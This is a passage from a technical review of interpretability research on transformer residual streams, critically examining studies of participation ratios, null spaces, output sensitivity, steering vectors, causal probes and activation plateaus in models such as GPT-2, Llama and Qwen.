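Oskin measured the PR at every layer of five models that shared the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers and 768 dimensions) and differed only in their random seeds. The PR fell to about 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise found that the PR and the entropy-based rank dipped in the middle layers of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

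The dip appears in different model families, but its meaning is unclear. The activations might spread over fewer directions in the middle layers, or the variance along one or two directions might become much larger. The second possibility is realistic, since Salfati found that two directions in GPT-2 hold 90% of the variance after an early layer, which is enough to keep the PR there below 2.5.

The largest set of measurements comes from Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, who studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and streams between 2,880 and 8,192 dimensions wide. Guda wanted to know whether wider models use more directions near the one that determines the next token. The method divides the activation at the last token of each prompt into parts:

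1. Find the token that the model predicts, and remove the activation's component along that token's row of the unembedding matrix.
2. Apply PCA to what is left, across all prompts. Compute the PR, round it to a whole number and keep that many leading directions. They form the subspace that Guda calls D.
3. Remove D and repeat the second step to obtain a subspace called S.
4. Put everything else into the remainder, F.

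The main set had 224 prompts with one-token answers. Guda measured the PR within each part at five depths and averaged the results. The PR in D ranged from 2.3 to 5.0 across ten instruction-tuned models and from 2.9 to 7.2 across eight base models. The PR in S averaged 10.5 for the instruction-tuned models, and the PR in F ranged from 33 to 65.

None of these numbers grew with the width of the stream. The two widest models, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, had a PR of 36 and 43 in the remainder, compared with 48 and 65 for the two narrowest, both versions of GPT-OSS. The prompts made much more difference, and on 96 openings for stories and other open-ended texts, the PR in D rose to between 5.9 and 23.4. Guda concludes that the count depends on how much the prompts require a model to distinguish, not on the model's capacity. The results of Chakraborty and colleagues fit this conclusion weakly. They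 divide the PR by its maximum possible value, and the result tended to be lower in larger models (a correlation of −0.51 across eight models). A constant count in a wider stream would produce such a decline, provided there were enough tokens.

D is probably close to the subspace ordinary PCA would find, and its small PR is not evidence that the output responds to only a few directions. Guda calls D "prediction-proximal", which makes it sound like a sensitive subspace, but only the first step of the method uses the prediction, and that step removes a single direction per prompt. The second step selects directions purely by variance. On the main prompt set, the predicted token's direction lay at an average angle of 84° to the leading directions of variance, so removing it should change them very little.

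The procedure also lowers the PR in D. If D has k directions, its PR cannot exceed k, and it will usually be well below k because the eigenvalues are unequal. With the 1/i spectrum, the PR is 48, so one would keep 48 directions, but the PR within them is only 12.

The design of the prompts may explain some of the remaining pattern. Guda wrote 14 questions and phrased each in 16 ways by varying four features of the wording, each with two forms. If each feature shifted the activation by a fixed vector, the differences due to wording would fit into four directions. The averages for the 14 questions can differ along at most 13 directions. Guda reports that D mostly reflects the wording and S mostly reflects the question. Their PRs, about 4 and 10.5, are close to what this design would produce in any model that represented the prompts simply.

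These objections concern the individual values more than the comparison between models, because Guda used the same prompts and procedure for all of them. The lack of growth with width is fairly convincing for D but less so for F, because the PR rises slowly as the tail of eigenvalues lengthens. If eigenvalues followed 1/i in every model, a stream of 2,880 dimensions would have a PR of 44 and one of 8,192 dimensions a PR of 56, even though the wider model used every additional direction. Such a small difference would be easy to miss with only 18 models and considerable variation between families.

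A PR of 33 to 65 also does not mean that the thousands of other directions in F are empty. Guda's interventions showed that the models need F at every step of generation.

### Venkatesh and Kurapath's rank table

Venkatesh and Kurapath reported a threshold rank rather than a PR. Using 200 prompts, they counted the singular values of the covariance matrix that were above 0.01 at three depths of two models. They defined the null-space fraction as (d − rank)/d. The last column of the table gives this fraction, calculated from their ranks with d = 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B.

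| Model | Depth | Rank | Null-space fraction as printed | (d − rank)/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1/4 | 57 | 94.3% | 98.6% |
| Llama | 1/2 | 59 | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama | 3/4 | 63 | 93.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen | 1/4 | 139 | 86.1% | 93.2% |
| Qwen | 1/2 | 127 | 87.3% | 93.8% |
| Qwen | 3/4 | 116 | 88.4% | 94.3% |

The printed fractions do not follow from the formula. All six equal 1 − rank/1000, as if both models had 1,000-dimensional streams. Elsewhere, Venkatesh and Kurapath use the correct widths and calculate that Llama has (4,096 − 57)/57 ≈ 70.9 null directions for each non-null direction. But they use the printed range of 86% to 94% when they estimate how much of a random perturbation has no effect on the output. The version of 1 April 2026 still contains the inconsistency, and the first author's web page for the paper, which lists it as accepted at an ICLR 2026 workshop, does not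 mention a correction.

Correcting the arithmetic makes the null space larger, which would help their argument if the ranks measured the right thing. The sample size is a more serious problem. Assuming one activation per prompt, which is how they compute their steering vectors, 200 prompts give a rank of at most 199 after centring. The formula would then yield a null-space fraction of at least 95.1% for Llama and 90.3% for Qwen, even if the activations varied equally in every direction. Most of the reported null space is therefore guaranteed by the number of prompts. (The printed fractions are all below these minimums, so they could not have come from the stated formula.)

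The ranks are well below 199, so the threshold excluded some directions that the sample could have revealed. But the rank given by an absolute threshold depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 would multiply the singular values of the covariance matrix by 100 and could raise the rank without changing the geometry. The difference between Llama's ranks of 57 to 63 and Qwen's of 116 to 139 is therefore difficult to interpret.

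With more data, the covariance matrix may have no null space. Wang used about 31,000 token activations from the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B and found that the matrix had full rank (1,024) throughout fine-tuning. Many eigenvalues were small, but none was zero to numerical precision.

In their proof, Venkatesh and Kurapath cite these ranks as effective ranks of the Jacobian J, but they did not compute J. The ranks, 57 to 139, describe how activations varied over 200 prompts. The size of J's null space in these two models has not been measured.

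### A null space that depends on the prompts

*AlphaSteer*, the refusal method built on the null space of harmless activations, shows in practice that a null space found from one set of prompts may be in use on another. Exact zeros are rare, so the method treats a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues of the uncentred covariance matrix as zero. Let P be the projection onto the corresponding eigenvectors. The steered activation is

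h′ = h + λΔPh

where λ now stands for the steering strength and Δ is the learned matrix. On harmless prompts, Ph is close to zero. On harmful ones, the method uses regularised regression to choose Δ so that ΔPh comes as close as possible to r, a difference-in-means vector for refusal.

Suppose, for example, that harmless activations have the form (x, y, 0) and harmful ones have the form (x, y, 2). The third axis is in the null space of the harmless activations, and P keeps only the third coordinate. If Δ multiplies that coordinate by r/2, the steering term is zero on every harmless prompt and r on every harmful one. The vector r can point in any direction, because P restricts only which part of the activation the steering term depends on, not the direction of steering.

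If harmful activations also had no component in the null space, Ph would be zero for them and no Δ could produce a refusal. *AlphaSteer* tested the method on 100 harmful questions, each disguised by seven kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). The average share of these prompts that the model resisted rose from 48% to 92% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 21% to 97% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 25% to 98% for Gemma-2-9B. The activations on harmful prompts must therefore have had usable components along directions where those on harmless prompts had almost none.

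A researcher who measured only the harmless prompts would have found very little variance along those directions and might have called them inert. The 4,000 or so directions that Venkatesh and Kurapath's prompts left out of the count in Llama could likewise be active on other prompts.

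## Measuring which directions the output responds to

The participation ratio (PR) counts the directions a model's output responds to when it is applied to the sensitivity matrix G instead of the covariance matrix C. Shafran and Geva did this for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, at five depths between 20% and 95% of the way through each model. To find out why a direction that represents a concept often fails to promote it, they studied 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations.

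For each concept, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini complete 304 openings, such as "The main takeaway is", with text that expressed the concept. It also completed each opening neutrally. From the activations on these texts, they computed difference-in-means vectors and trained linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that detects the concept from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and its weights can also serve as a steering vector. The researchers also listed the tokens that appeared in the concept's texts but never in the neutral ones. The total probability of those tokens measures how strongly the model's next-token prediction expresses the concept.

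### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Let r be a vector with a 1 for every token on the concept's list and a 0 for every other token, so that rᵀp is the concept's probability. A small step along v changes the logits by Jv and the probabilities by FJv, because F is the Jacobian of the softmax. The concept's probability therefore changes by about rᵀFJv. Since F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, this is the covariance of r and Jv over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

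rᵀFJv = σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

The factor σ(Jv) is the capacity of v, and Shafran and Geva call σ(r) the responsiveness. Because r contains only zeros and ones, σ(r) equals √(m(1 − m)), where m is the concept's current probability. Responsiveness therefore doesn't depend on the steering vector, and it falls from 0.5 when m is 0.5 to 0.1 when m is 0.01 and 0.01 when m is 0.0001. The correlation is the alignment, which is negative when the step favours other tokens over the concept's. A step with a capacity of 0.2 and an alignment of 0.4 would raise a concept's probability from 1% to about 1.8%, since 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.008.

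Shafran and Geva steered with difference-in-means vectors on 16,000 passages of web text and compared the top and bottom quarters of cases on each factor. Low capacity reduced the gain in the concept's probability by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could turn the gain into a loss. A position in a prompt can also have high capacity but low alignment. When they steered towards "green" in "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last position had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Steering at "green", seven tokens earlier, had a first-order effect 3.2 times as large as steering at the last position.

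The output's responsiveness limits what even a well-chosen vector can do. At strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Random vectors showed the same pattern.

### The number of sensitive directions

Llama's Jacobian has more than 500 million entries in every context, so Shafran and Geva never constructed it. Automatic differentiation gives Jv by carrying v forwards through the remaining layers. They multiplied the result by F and carried it backwards to obtain Gv. Such products are enough to find the eigenvalues of G, which they examined separately for each context. The median PR was 24.8 for Gemma, 47.2 for Llama, 30.1 for Mistral and 23.3 for Qwen, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the width of the residual stream. It rose with depth, from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones.

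These counts are low partly because few continuations are plausible in any one context. G = JᵀFJ cannot have a higher rank than F. If only 20 tokens have a noticeable probability, F has at most 19 non-negligible eigenvalues, and so does G, even if J treats all directions equally. But for a given prompt, F is the same at every depth, so the rise in the count with depth must come from J. A nudge to an early layer passes through many more layers, each of which stretches some directions more than others, and this probably concentrates its effect in fewer directions.

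The PR also doesn't measure how much sensitivity lies outside the leading directions. The 1/i spectrum has almost the same PR as Llama's median, but the 1/i spectrum has half of its total beyond the first 48 directions. Shafran and Geva's count therefore shows that sensitivity is very uneven, but it can't support their conclusion that only a low-rank subspace affects the output.

Their check on 64 random directions supports using G to predict the size of an effect, since the predicted divergence tracked the observed one up to a strength of 128. The agreement generally improved for tokens further ahead, up to 16 positions, but worsened slightly in Qwen. They do not say at what strength the prediction fails. It must fail eventually, because the predicted divergence grows as α² without limit, while normalisation ensures that lengthening a vector already much longer than the activation hardly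 changes the output.

The test of responsiveness suggests that vectors aimed at a concept leave the reliable range much sooner than random ones. Steering shifted substantial probability to previously unlikely tokens only at strengths of 10 or more, most clearly in Llama and Mistral. A prediction that weights tokens by their original probabilities is unlikely to be accurate after such a shift. At those strengths, the average fluency rating was also below 0.6 out of 1.

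An earlier study of GPT-2, *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), measured how perturbing an activation changed the model's prediction loss. The effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude with the direction of the perturbation, and the perturbation's length predicted it poorly. A first-order estimate, which used a single gradient instead of the whole matrix, predicted the effect better, especially for small perturbations and in later layers.

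### How much of a steering vector the output responds to

To compare kinds of vectors, Shafran and Geva scaled them all to unit length and added up their capacities over the current output position and the next eight. Difference-in-means vectors had 90.4% more capacity than isotropic random directions, and probes had 37.6% more.

These advantages are small, since the dilution rule predicts that a vector entirely inside the sensitive subspace would have 9 to 12 times the capacity of a random one in these four models. Each kind of vector's energy fraction is roughly the square of its capacity ratio (1.904 for difference-in-means vectors, 1.376 for probes) times k/d, where k is the median PR.

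| Model | d | Median PR of G | Random direction | Difference-in-means vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 24.8 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 47.2 | 1.2% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 30.1 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 23.3 | 0.7% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

The last three columns are estimated energy fractions. The estimates use the same pooled capacity ratios for every model and falsely assume that the output is equally sensitive to all directions in the subspace. Still, even if the true fractions were twice as large, more than 90% of every vector's energy would lie outside the subspace. Steering vectors seem to have almost as little of their energy inside it as random vectors do.

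Difference-in-means vectors may have an advantage because activations vary more along sensitive directions. Olmo and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the full explanation, at least in GPT-2. From layer 3 onwards, the loss changed faster along differences between real activations than along isotropic random directions or random directions matched to the activations' covariance. Shafran and Geva used only isotropic controls.

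### Causal probes

If the part of a vector outside the sensitive subspace is useless, removing it should make steering more effective. Shafran and Geva tested this by training probes inside the subspace, which they call causal probes. For each concept and layer, they averaged G over the training texts and over output positions up to seven tokens ahead, and took the leading eigenvectors of the average. They then trained a probe in the usual way, but projected it back onto these eigenvectors after every step.

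Another language model rated the steered text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept, and the score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings. With 128 eigenvectors, causal probes improved the median score over ordinary probes by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. The gains were largest in early and middle layers. Causal probes had a median detection accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, so most of the information for detecting a concept was also in the sensitive subspace.

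Shafran and Geva selected the steering strength separately for each method, from 14 values up to 100, so an ordinary probe could make up for low capacity with a longer step. It still did worse, which suggests either that its ineffective part disrupts the model, as the effect of normalisation would predict, or that causal probes are better aligned with their concepts. Most of the causal probes' gain came from the ratings for concept expression, not fluency.

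Shafran and Geva left out an important control, though: they did not train probes inside a random or high-variance subspace of 128 dimensions. Any such restriction would give a probe fewer ways to exploit accidental features of the training texts, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to sensitivity. Ordinary difference-in-means vectors also often steered about as well as causal probes, even though they lie mostly outside the subspace. The 128 dimensions are also about three to five times the median PR, and models with a higher PR continued to benefit as the number of eigenvectors increased. Averaging G over contexts may explain this, but so could a long tail of moderately sensitive directions.

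### Detecting a concept without being able to steer it

A probe works if activations differ between texts with a concept and texts without it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows that probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether steering will work. In Gemma-2-2B, a probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering with difference-in-means vectors at early layers did not change the probability of the target answer.

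Billa attributes the failure to poor alignment with the unembedding matrix W_U. The logit lens applies W_U directly to an intermediate activation to get a provisional prediction at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, these predictions were never correct in the first 16 of the 26 layers and improved sharply from about layer 18. Steering worked where the predictions were accurate. Adding a vector for Paris at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but adding it at layer 13 had no effect. Across 24 concepts, a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer correlated with its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

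The early layers did respond to small random perturbations. Billa also measured how far these perturbations moved the logits, and steering tended to work worst at the layers where the logits moved furthest (a correlation of −0.71). In Shafran and Geva's terms, this suggests low alignment more than low capacity. But random perturbations don't measure the capacity of the steering vectors themselves, and Billa's main test considers only the probability of a single next token. Causal probes improved most in early and middle layers, so steering may still work there.

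The gap between detection and control can be even wider. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about invented places and people, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated these questions from questions about real ones. But steering with the difference-in-means vector made the model invent more answers. A vector built from the rows of W_U for words that begin refusals did produce refusals, and its cosine with the difference-in-means vector was −0.06.

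Galeone and colleagues found that a low cosine between the detecting and the controlling direction does not predict poor steering. They could control whether the model wrapped its answers in code formatting with a direction that also detected the formatting perfectly well, but this direction was nearly perpendicular to a second detecting direction, computed from activations. Many directions can detect the same thing. In the experiment on invented questions, for example, two accurate detectors had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other.

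Two directions with a high cosine similarity can also have very different effects on the output. Galeone and colleagues rotated a detecting direction by 15° towards the refusal vector, which left it with a cosine of 0.97 to the original. Refusals on a harder set of invented questions rose from 13% to 60%, as would be expected if a small component of a vector produces most of its effect.

These results show that a direction can be useful for detecting a property without being useful for controlling it. This is slightly different from showing that a direction can have high variance and little effect on the output, because a probe can be highly accurate using low-variance directions if the two groups differ consistently along them. Quemy's experiment on the last layer of GPT-2 small gives more direct evidence about variance, since the highest-variance directions affected the output less than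 random ones did.

### Dormant directions

The output can also be sensitive to directions along which activations hardly vary. Makelov and colleagues called these directions dormant in 2023 and illustrated them with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

0 × (first value) + 2 × (second value) + 1 × (third value)

The output therefore always equals x. The first value varies but has no effect, the second never varies but would have a large effect if it did, and the third varies and determines the output.

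Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and an experimenter copies the component along (1, 1, 0) from a run with input 5, where the values are (5, 0, 5). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as it would be for an input of 5, even though the third value, which normally carries the signal, has not changed. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found a direction inside one layer that seemed to encode the order of two names in a sentence, although earlier analysis indicated that the layer contributes almost nothing to that task.

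In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling this an illusion. Makelov and colleagues' test removes the part of a direction that lies in the null space of the next weight matrix and checks whether the effect survives. When Wu and colleagues applied the test to the third value of the tiny network, which does carry the signal, the effect dropped by 80%, so the test would reject the correct answer as well. They also argued that the direction in GPT-2 was too weak to count as a finding, because copying along it produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time. They held that activations naturally vary along null directions and saw no reason to require otherwise.

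Neither side disputes that causally disconnected and dormant directions exist, which is what matters for steering. They disagree about whether an intervention that exploits both kinds of direction reveals a variable the model actually uses.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose settling individual cases by comparing the effect of a learned direction with that of copying the whole activation. They prove that, to first order, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of the activation add up to the effect of copying all of it. In the tiny network, copying along (1, 1, 0) adds 4 to the output, copying along (1, −1, 0) subtracts 4, and copying the third value adds 4, so copying the whole activation adds 4. The dormant value contributes nothing to this total because its contributions along the first two directions cancel, but copying along (1, 1, 0) alone includes only one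 of them.

A direction trained to have a large effect can change the answer more than copying the whole activation does. At the last layer, copying the whole activation at the final position changes the answer exactly as much as changing the input does. In a sentiment task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single trained direction changed the answer three times as much. Tanyel and Ayvaz found excess effects like this on almost all tasks across fourteen models. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation instead of rewarding larger effects.

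Steering is meant to change the output, so using a dormant direction isn't necessarily a fault. Low-variance directions can be useful. The trained vectors in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* lie mostly outside the high-variance subspace, yet one fixed vector at each steered layer recovered over 85% of the improvement from reinforcement learning on most of the tasks.

### The angle between the two subspaces

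Two studies come close to measuring how the directions in which activations vary align with the directions to which the output is sensitive, but each uses only one sensitive direction per prompt or task. Guda describes the predicted token's row of W_U as nearly orthogonal to the leading directions of variance. But an isotropic random direction would also be nearly orthogonal to them in a residual stream this wide, so this does not show that models separate the directions of variation from those of sensitivity.

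Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle θ between the average change in the activation when the input changes, which is essentially a difference-in-means vector, and the average gradient of the answer. They prove that under certain conditions the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to that of the whole activation, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

For the sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the measured angle is about 79° (a cosine of 0.19), which gives a ratio of 3.14. The vector therefore has only 3.6% of its energy along the direction to which the answer is most sensitive, but this is still over 30 times as much as a random vector would have in 896 dimensions.

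Neither study compares whole subspaces, and no one appears to have done so for a large model by measuring the angles between the leading eigenvectors of C and G. The calculation itself is simple. If the columns of Q_C and Q_G are the k leading eigenvectors of each matrix, the average share of a sensitive direction's energy that lies in the high-variance subspace is

‖Q_CᵀQ_G‖² / k

where the numerator is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Unrelated subspaces would give about k/d, or 1.1% for 47 directions in Llama. A much higher value would justify using activation statistics as a substitute for gradients, while a value near or below 1.1% would mean that the high-variance subspace reveals almost nothing about where the output is sensitive.

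## Experiments that add random or orthogonal directions

If most directions have little effect on the output, adding a random vector to a steering vector should barely change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this without computing gradients, by steering the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they compared the difference-in-means vector v with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. Pre-trained classifiers scored the generated text for the trait on a scale from 0 to 1.

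They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one, and they treated two sets of scores as equivalent if d was below 0.2. Over 100 test prompts and ten random choices of v⊥, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. These values are close to what chance would produce, since two independent batches of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average.

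The results were less uniform with 50 random directions per trait. The average d ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 and exceeded the paper's cut-off in three of the ten cases (sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama). Raising the steering strength α to 3 made little difference, and the scores for v and v + v⊥ stayed close throughout.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested prompts with unfamiliar topics and genres. The largest values of d in this experiment, about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, came from the ordinary prompts. They attribute these values to the classifiers, whose scores vary more for abstract traits. But d divides by the standard deviation, so more variable scores would raise it only if the averages were also unreliable. They may be, because the appendix describes a pool of 50 evaluation prompts covering all three conditions. With about 17 prompts in each, chance would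 give a d of 0.27 on average. A sample that small could also hide a real difference.

### What equal trait scores can show

The random vector had a length of 1, whereas v was a difference between averages and was not rescaled. The paper reports neither the length of v nor that of the activations. If v had a length of 10, adding v⊥ would turn it by less than 6° and leave a cosine of 0.995 with the original, which would be a very weak test. If v had a length of 1, the same addition would turn it by 45°, which would be a fairly strong test.

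Shafran and Geva needed strengths of 10 or more to make previously unlikely tokens much more probable, even with vectors aimed at a concept. A random step of length 1, or even 3, would therefore probably do very little whether or not a null space exists.

The test also requires v to have an effect of its own, because two vectors that do nothing would produce the same scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that v reliably shifted behaviour, and they plot scores from a strength of 0 upwards, but their tables give d only between two steered conditions. A d of 0.12 between v and v + v⊥ would be impressive if steering with v had changed the score by a d of 1, but uninformative if it had changed the score by a d of 0.1.

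This matters most for their most striking result. They compared v with the first principal component of the activations, and for sentiment in Llama the two had a cosine of −0.54 but a d of only 0.19. Suppose both vectors have the same length and the trait responds linearly. The principal component can then be written as

−0.54v + 0.84w

where w is perpendicular to v and just as long. The first term pushes sentiment the wrong way, so for the whole vector to match v, w would need 1.8 times v's effect on sentiment (1.54/0.84). Far from being null, w would be a better steering vector than v.

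A simpler explanation is that neither vector had much effect. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so reversing it would change the cosine to +0.54 and, in a linear model, reverse the effect on sentiment. Steering with −v would have been a useful control, because if v and −v also received similar scores, the comparison could not distinguish opposite interventions.

Even if v works well, equal trait scores don't show that v⊥ has no effect on the output. Suppose the output responds equally to all 4,096 directions, but the trait score depends on only one of them. If v has a cosine of 0.2 with that direction, a random vector of the same length, with a typical cosine of 0.016, has only 8% of v's effect on the trait. The two steering vectors would then produce similar trait scores even though J had no null space.

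### The logit test

Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured the logits directly, this time with a v⊥ as long as v. They recorded how far steering with v moved the next-token logits and how much further adding v⊥ moved them. They then divided the shift from adding v⊥ by the distance between the logits under v and those under v_rand, an unrelated random vector of the same length. This ratio, R, was below 1 in every case, which they took as confirmation that orthogonal perturbations disrupt the output less than random ones.

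The first four columns of numbers below come from their measurements. The last column gives the R expected if v and the random vectors moved the logits in perpendicular directions.

| Model and trait | Moved by v | Moved by adding v⊥ | v⊥ relative to v | R reported | R expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
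| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Llama, sentiment | 87.7 | 61.8 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
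| Llama, agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The orthogonal vectors clearly affected the model's output. For formality in Qwen, v⊥ moved the logits 94% as far as steering did, and for truthfulness it moved them further.

An R below 1 is not evidence of a null space either. In thousands of dimensions, v_rand is almost perpendicular to v, so v⊥ and v_rand are practically the same kind of vector. The numerator measures the effect of adding such a vector to v, and the denominator measures the effect of replacing v with one. Replacement is the bigger change because, by Pythagoras, v − v_rand is about √2 times as long as v. If the output were equally sensitive in every direction, R would be about 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's values, 0.67 to 0.73, are close to this.

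More generally, suppose v moves the logits by a, and a random vector of the same length moves them by b in a perpendicular direction. Then

R = b / √(a² + b²)

which is below 1 for any a above zero. The formula comes close to most of the reported ratios, so R adds little to the simpler comparison between b and a.

That comparison doesn't prove that Qwen is equally sensitive in every direction. A steering vector with no more energy in a small sensitive subspace than a random vector would also give b ≈ a. In Llama, v moved the logits 1.2 to 1.9 times as far as v⊥, which is in line with Shafran and Geva's finding that difference-in-means vectors have 1.9 times the capacity of random ones. (They weighted tokens by probability, so the two measurements are only roughly comparable.)

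The distances also suggest that v itself had a modest immediate effect. Qwen has about 152,000 logits, so a total distance of 43.7 is a typical shift of 0.11 per logit. Across all ten cases, the typical shift was between 0.1 and 0.6. Likely tokens may have shifted more than average, and small changes can accumulate over a long text, but shifts this small make it even more necessary to compare steered text directly with unsteered text.

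### Activation plateaus

Small random perturbations might also have little effect because later layers damp them. If so, a larger step in the same direction could have a large effect. Researchers use the term "activation plateau" for the region around an activation where changes hardly affect later layers.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found such regions in an early layer of GPT-2 small. They rotated the activation towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. When they started from a real activation, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moved the activation by 68% of its own length. When they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance, they found no such plateau.

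Their motivation was a theory called computation in superposition. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, the feature directions must overlap, and each active feature produces a little noise along the others. The model would need to suppress that noise to compute reliably. A commenter objected that plateaus don't require superposition, because any model that behaves correctly should treat many slightly different activations alike.

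Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured the width of the plateau at the same layer as a distance in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. Activations there typically have a length of about 56. When they moved an activation in a straight line towards another one, the last layer's activations changed fastest after an average distance of 21 if the target was real and 26 if it was artificial. Adding a unit vector like the v⊥ in the trait tests would move an activation only about a twentieth of either distance, although lengths in GPT-2 do not carry over directly to Llama or Qwen.

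The KL divergence grows with the square of the step length even when the logits change in proportion to the step, so a flat start to its curve is not in itself evidence of damping. The distance between late activations is a better measure because without damping it would rise in a straight line. Giglemiani and colleagues used this distance for their main results and found that it rose slowly at first and then sharply.

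The plateaus come from the feed-forward (MLP) parts of the layers. In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved GPT-2 Large's activation from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt and then switched abruptly to that of the second. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, whereas holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The switch became sharper with each layer between the change and the measurement. It was almost as sharp in the version of the model without LayerNorm, so normalisation is not needed for it.

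Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that the Jacobians of the MLPs were small on the plateaus and large at the boundaries. Any method that measures sensitivity only at the original activation may therefore miss directions that have a small response there but lead to a boundary further out.

Models seem to learn plateaus during training. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found none in randomly initialised models, and the boundaries between plateaus were sharper in larger models and after more training. Moving from one prompt's activations to another's typically crossed one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of individual units switched on or off along the way.

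In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) connect the boundaries to steering. They rotated activations through a full circle in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how quickly the output of a block of layers changed. Real activations lay in regions of slow change, which they call basins. When activations were rotated towards random directions, the output changed fastest at about 90°, where nothing of the original activation remains. A region of rapid change usually separated two real activations, whereas pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones tended to share a basin.

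Finlayson and colleagues made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse to answer "Why is the sky blue?" by moving the first token of its response into a refusal basin. They also steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing each token's strength so that the activation landed in the middle of the Chinese basin. On ordinary web text, the most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength and 58.6% for the unscaled vector. On Wikipedia text, the advantage over the best fixed strength was only one percentage point. The results support the idea that steering crosses a boundary, although a well-chosen fixed strength worked nearly as well.

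### Isotropic and covariance-matched controls

The choice of random direction affects how unusual a steering vector appears. Venkatesh and Kurapath used isotropic directions, which have much less of their energy in the high-variance subspace than covariance-matched directions do.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared isotropic and covariance-matched random directions at layer 6 of GPT-2 small over about 2 million tokens. Covariance-matched directions changed the model's predictions more than isotropic ones of the same length. Some of the model's apparent sensitivity to meaningful directions therefore disappears when covariance-matched directions are used as the control. Every direction they took from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to break activations into a few active components, had more effect than an isotropic direction,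 but only some had more effect than a covariance-matched one.

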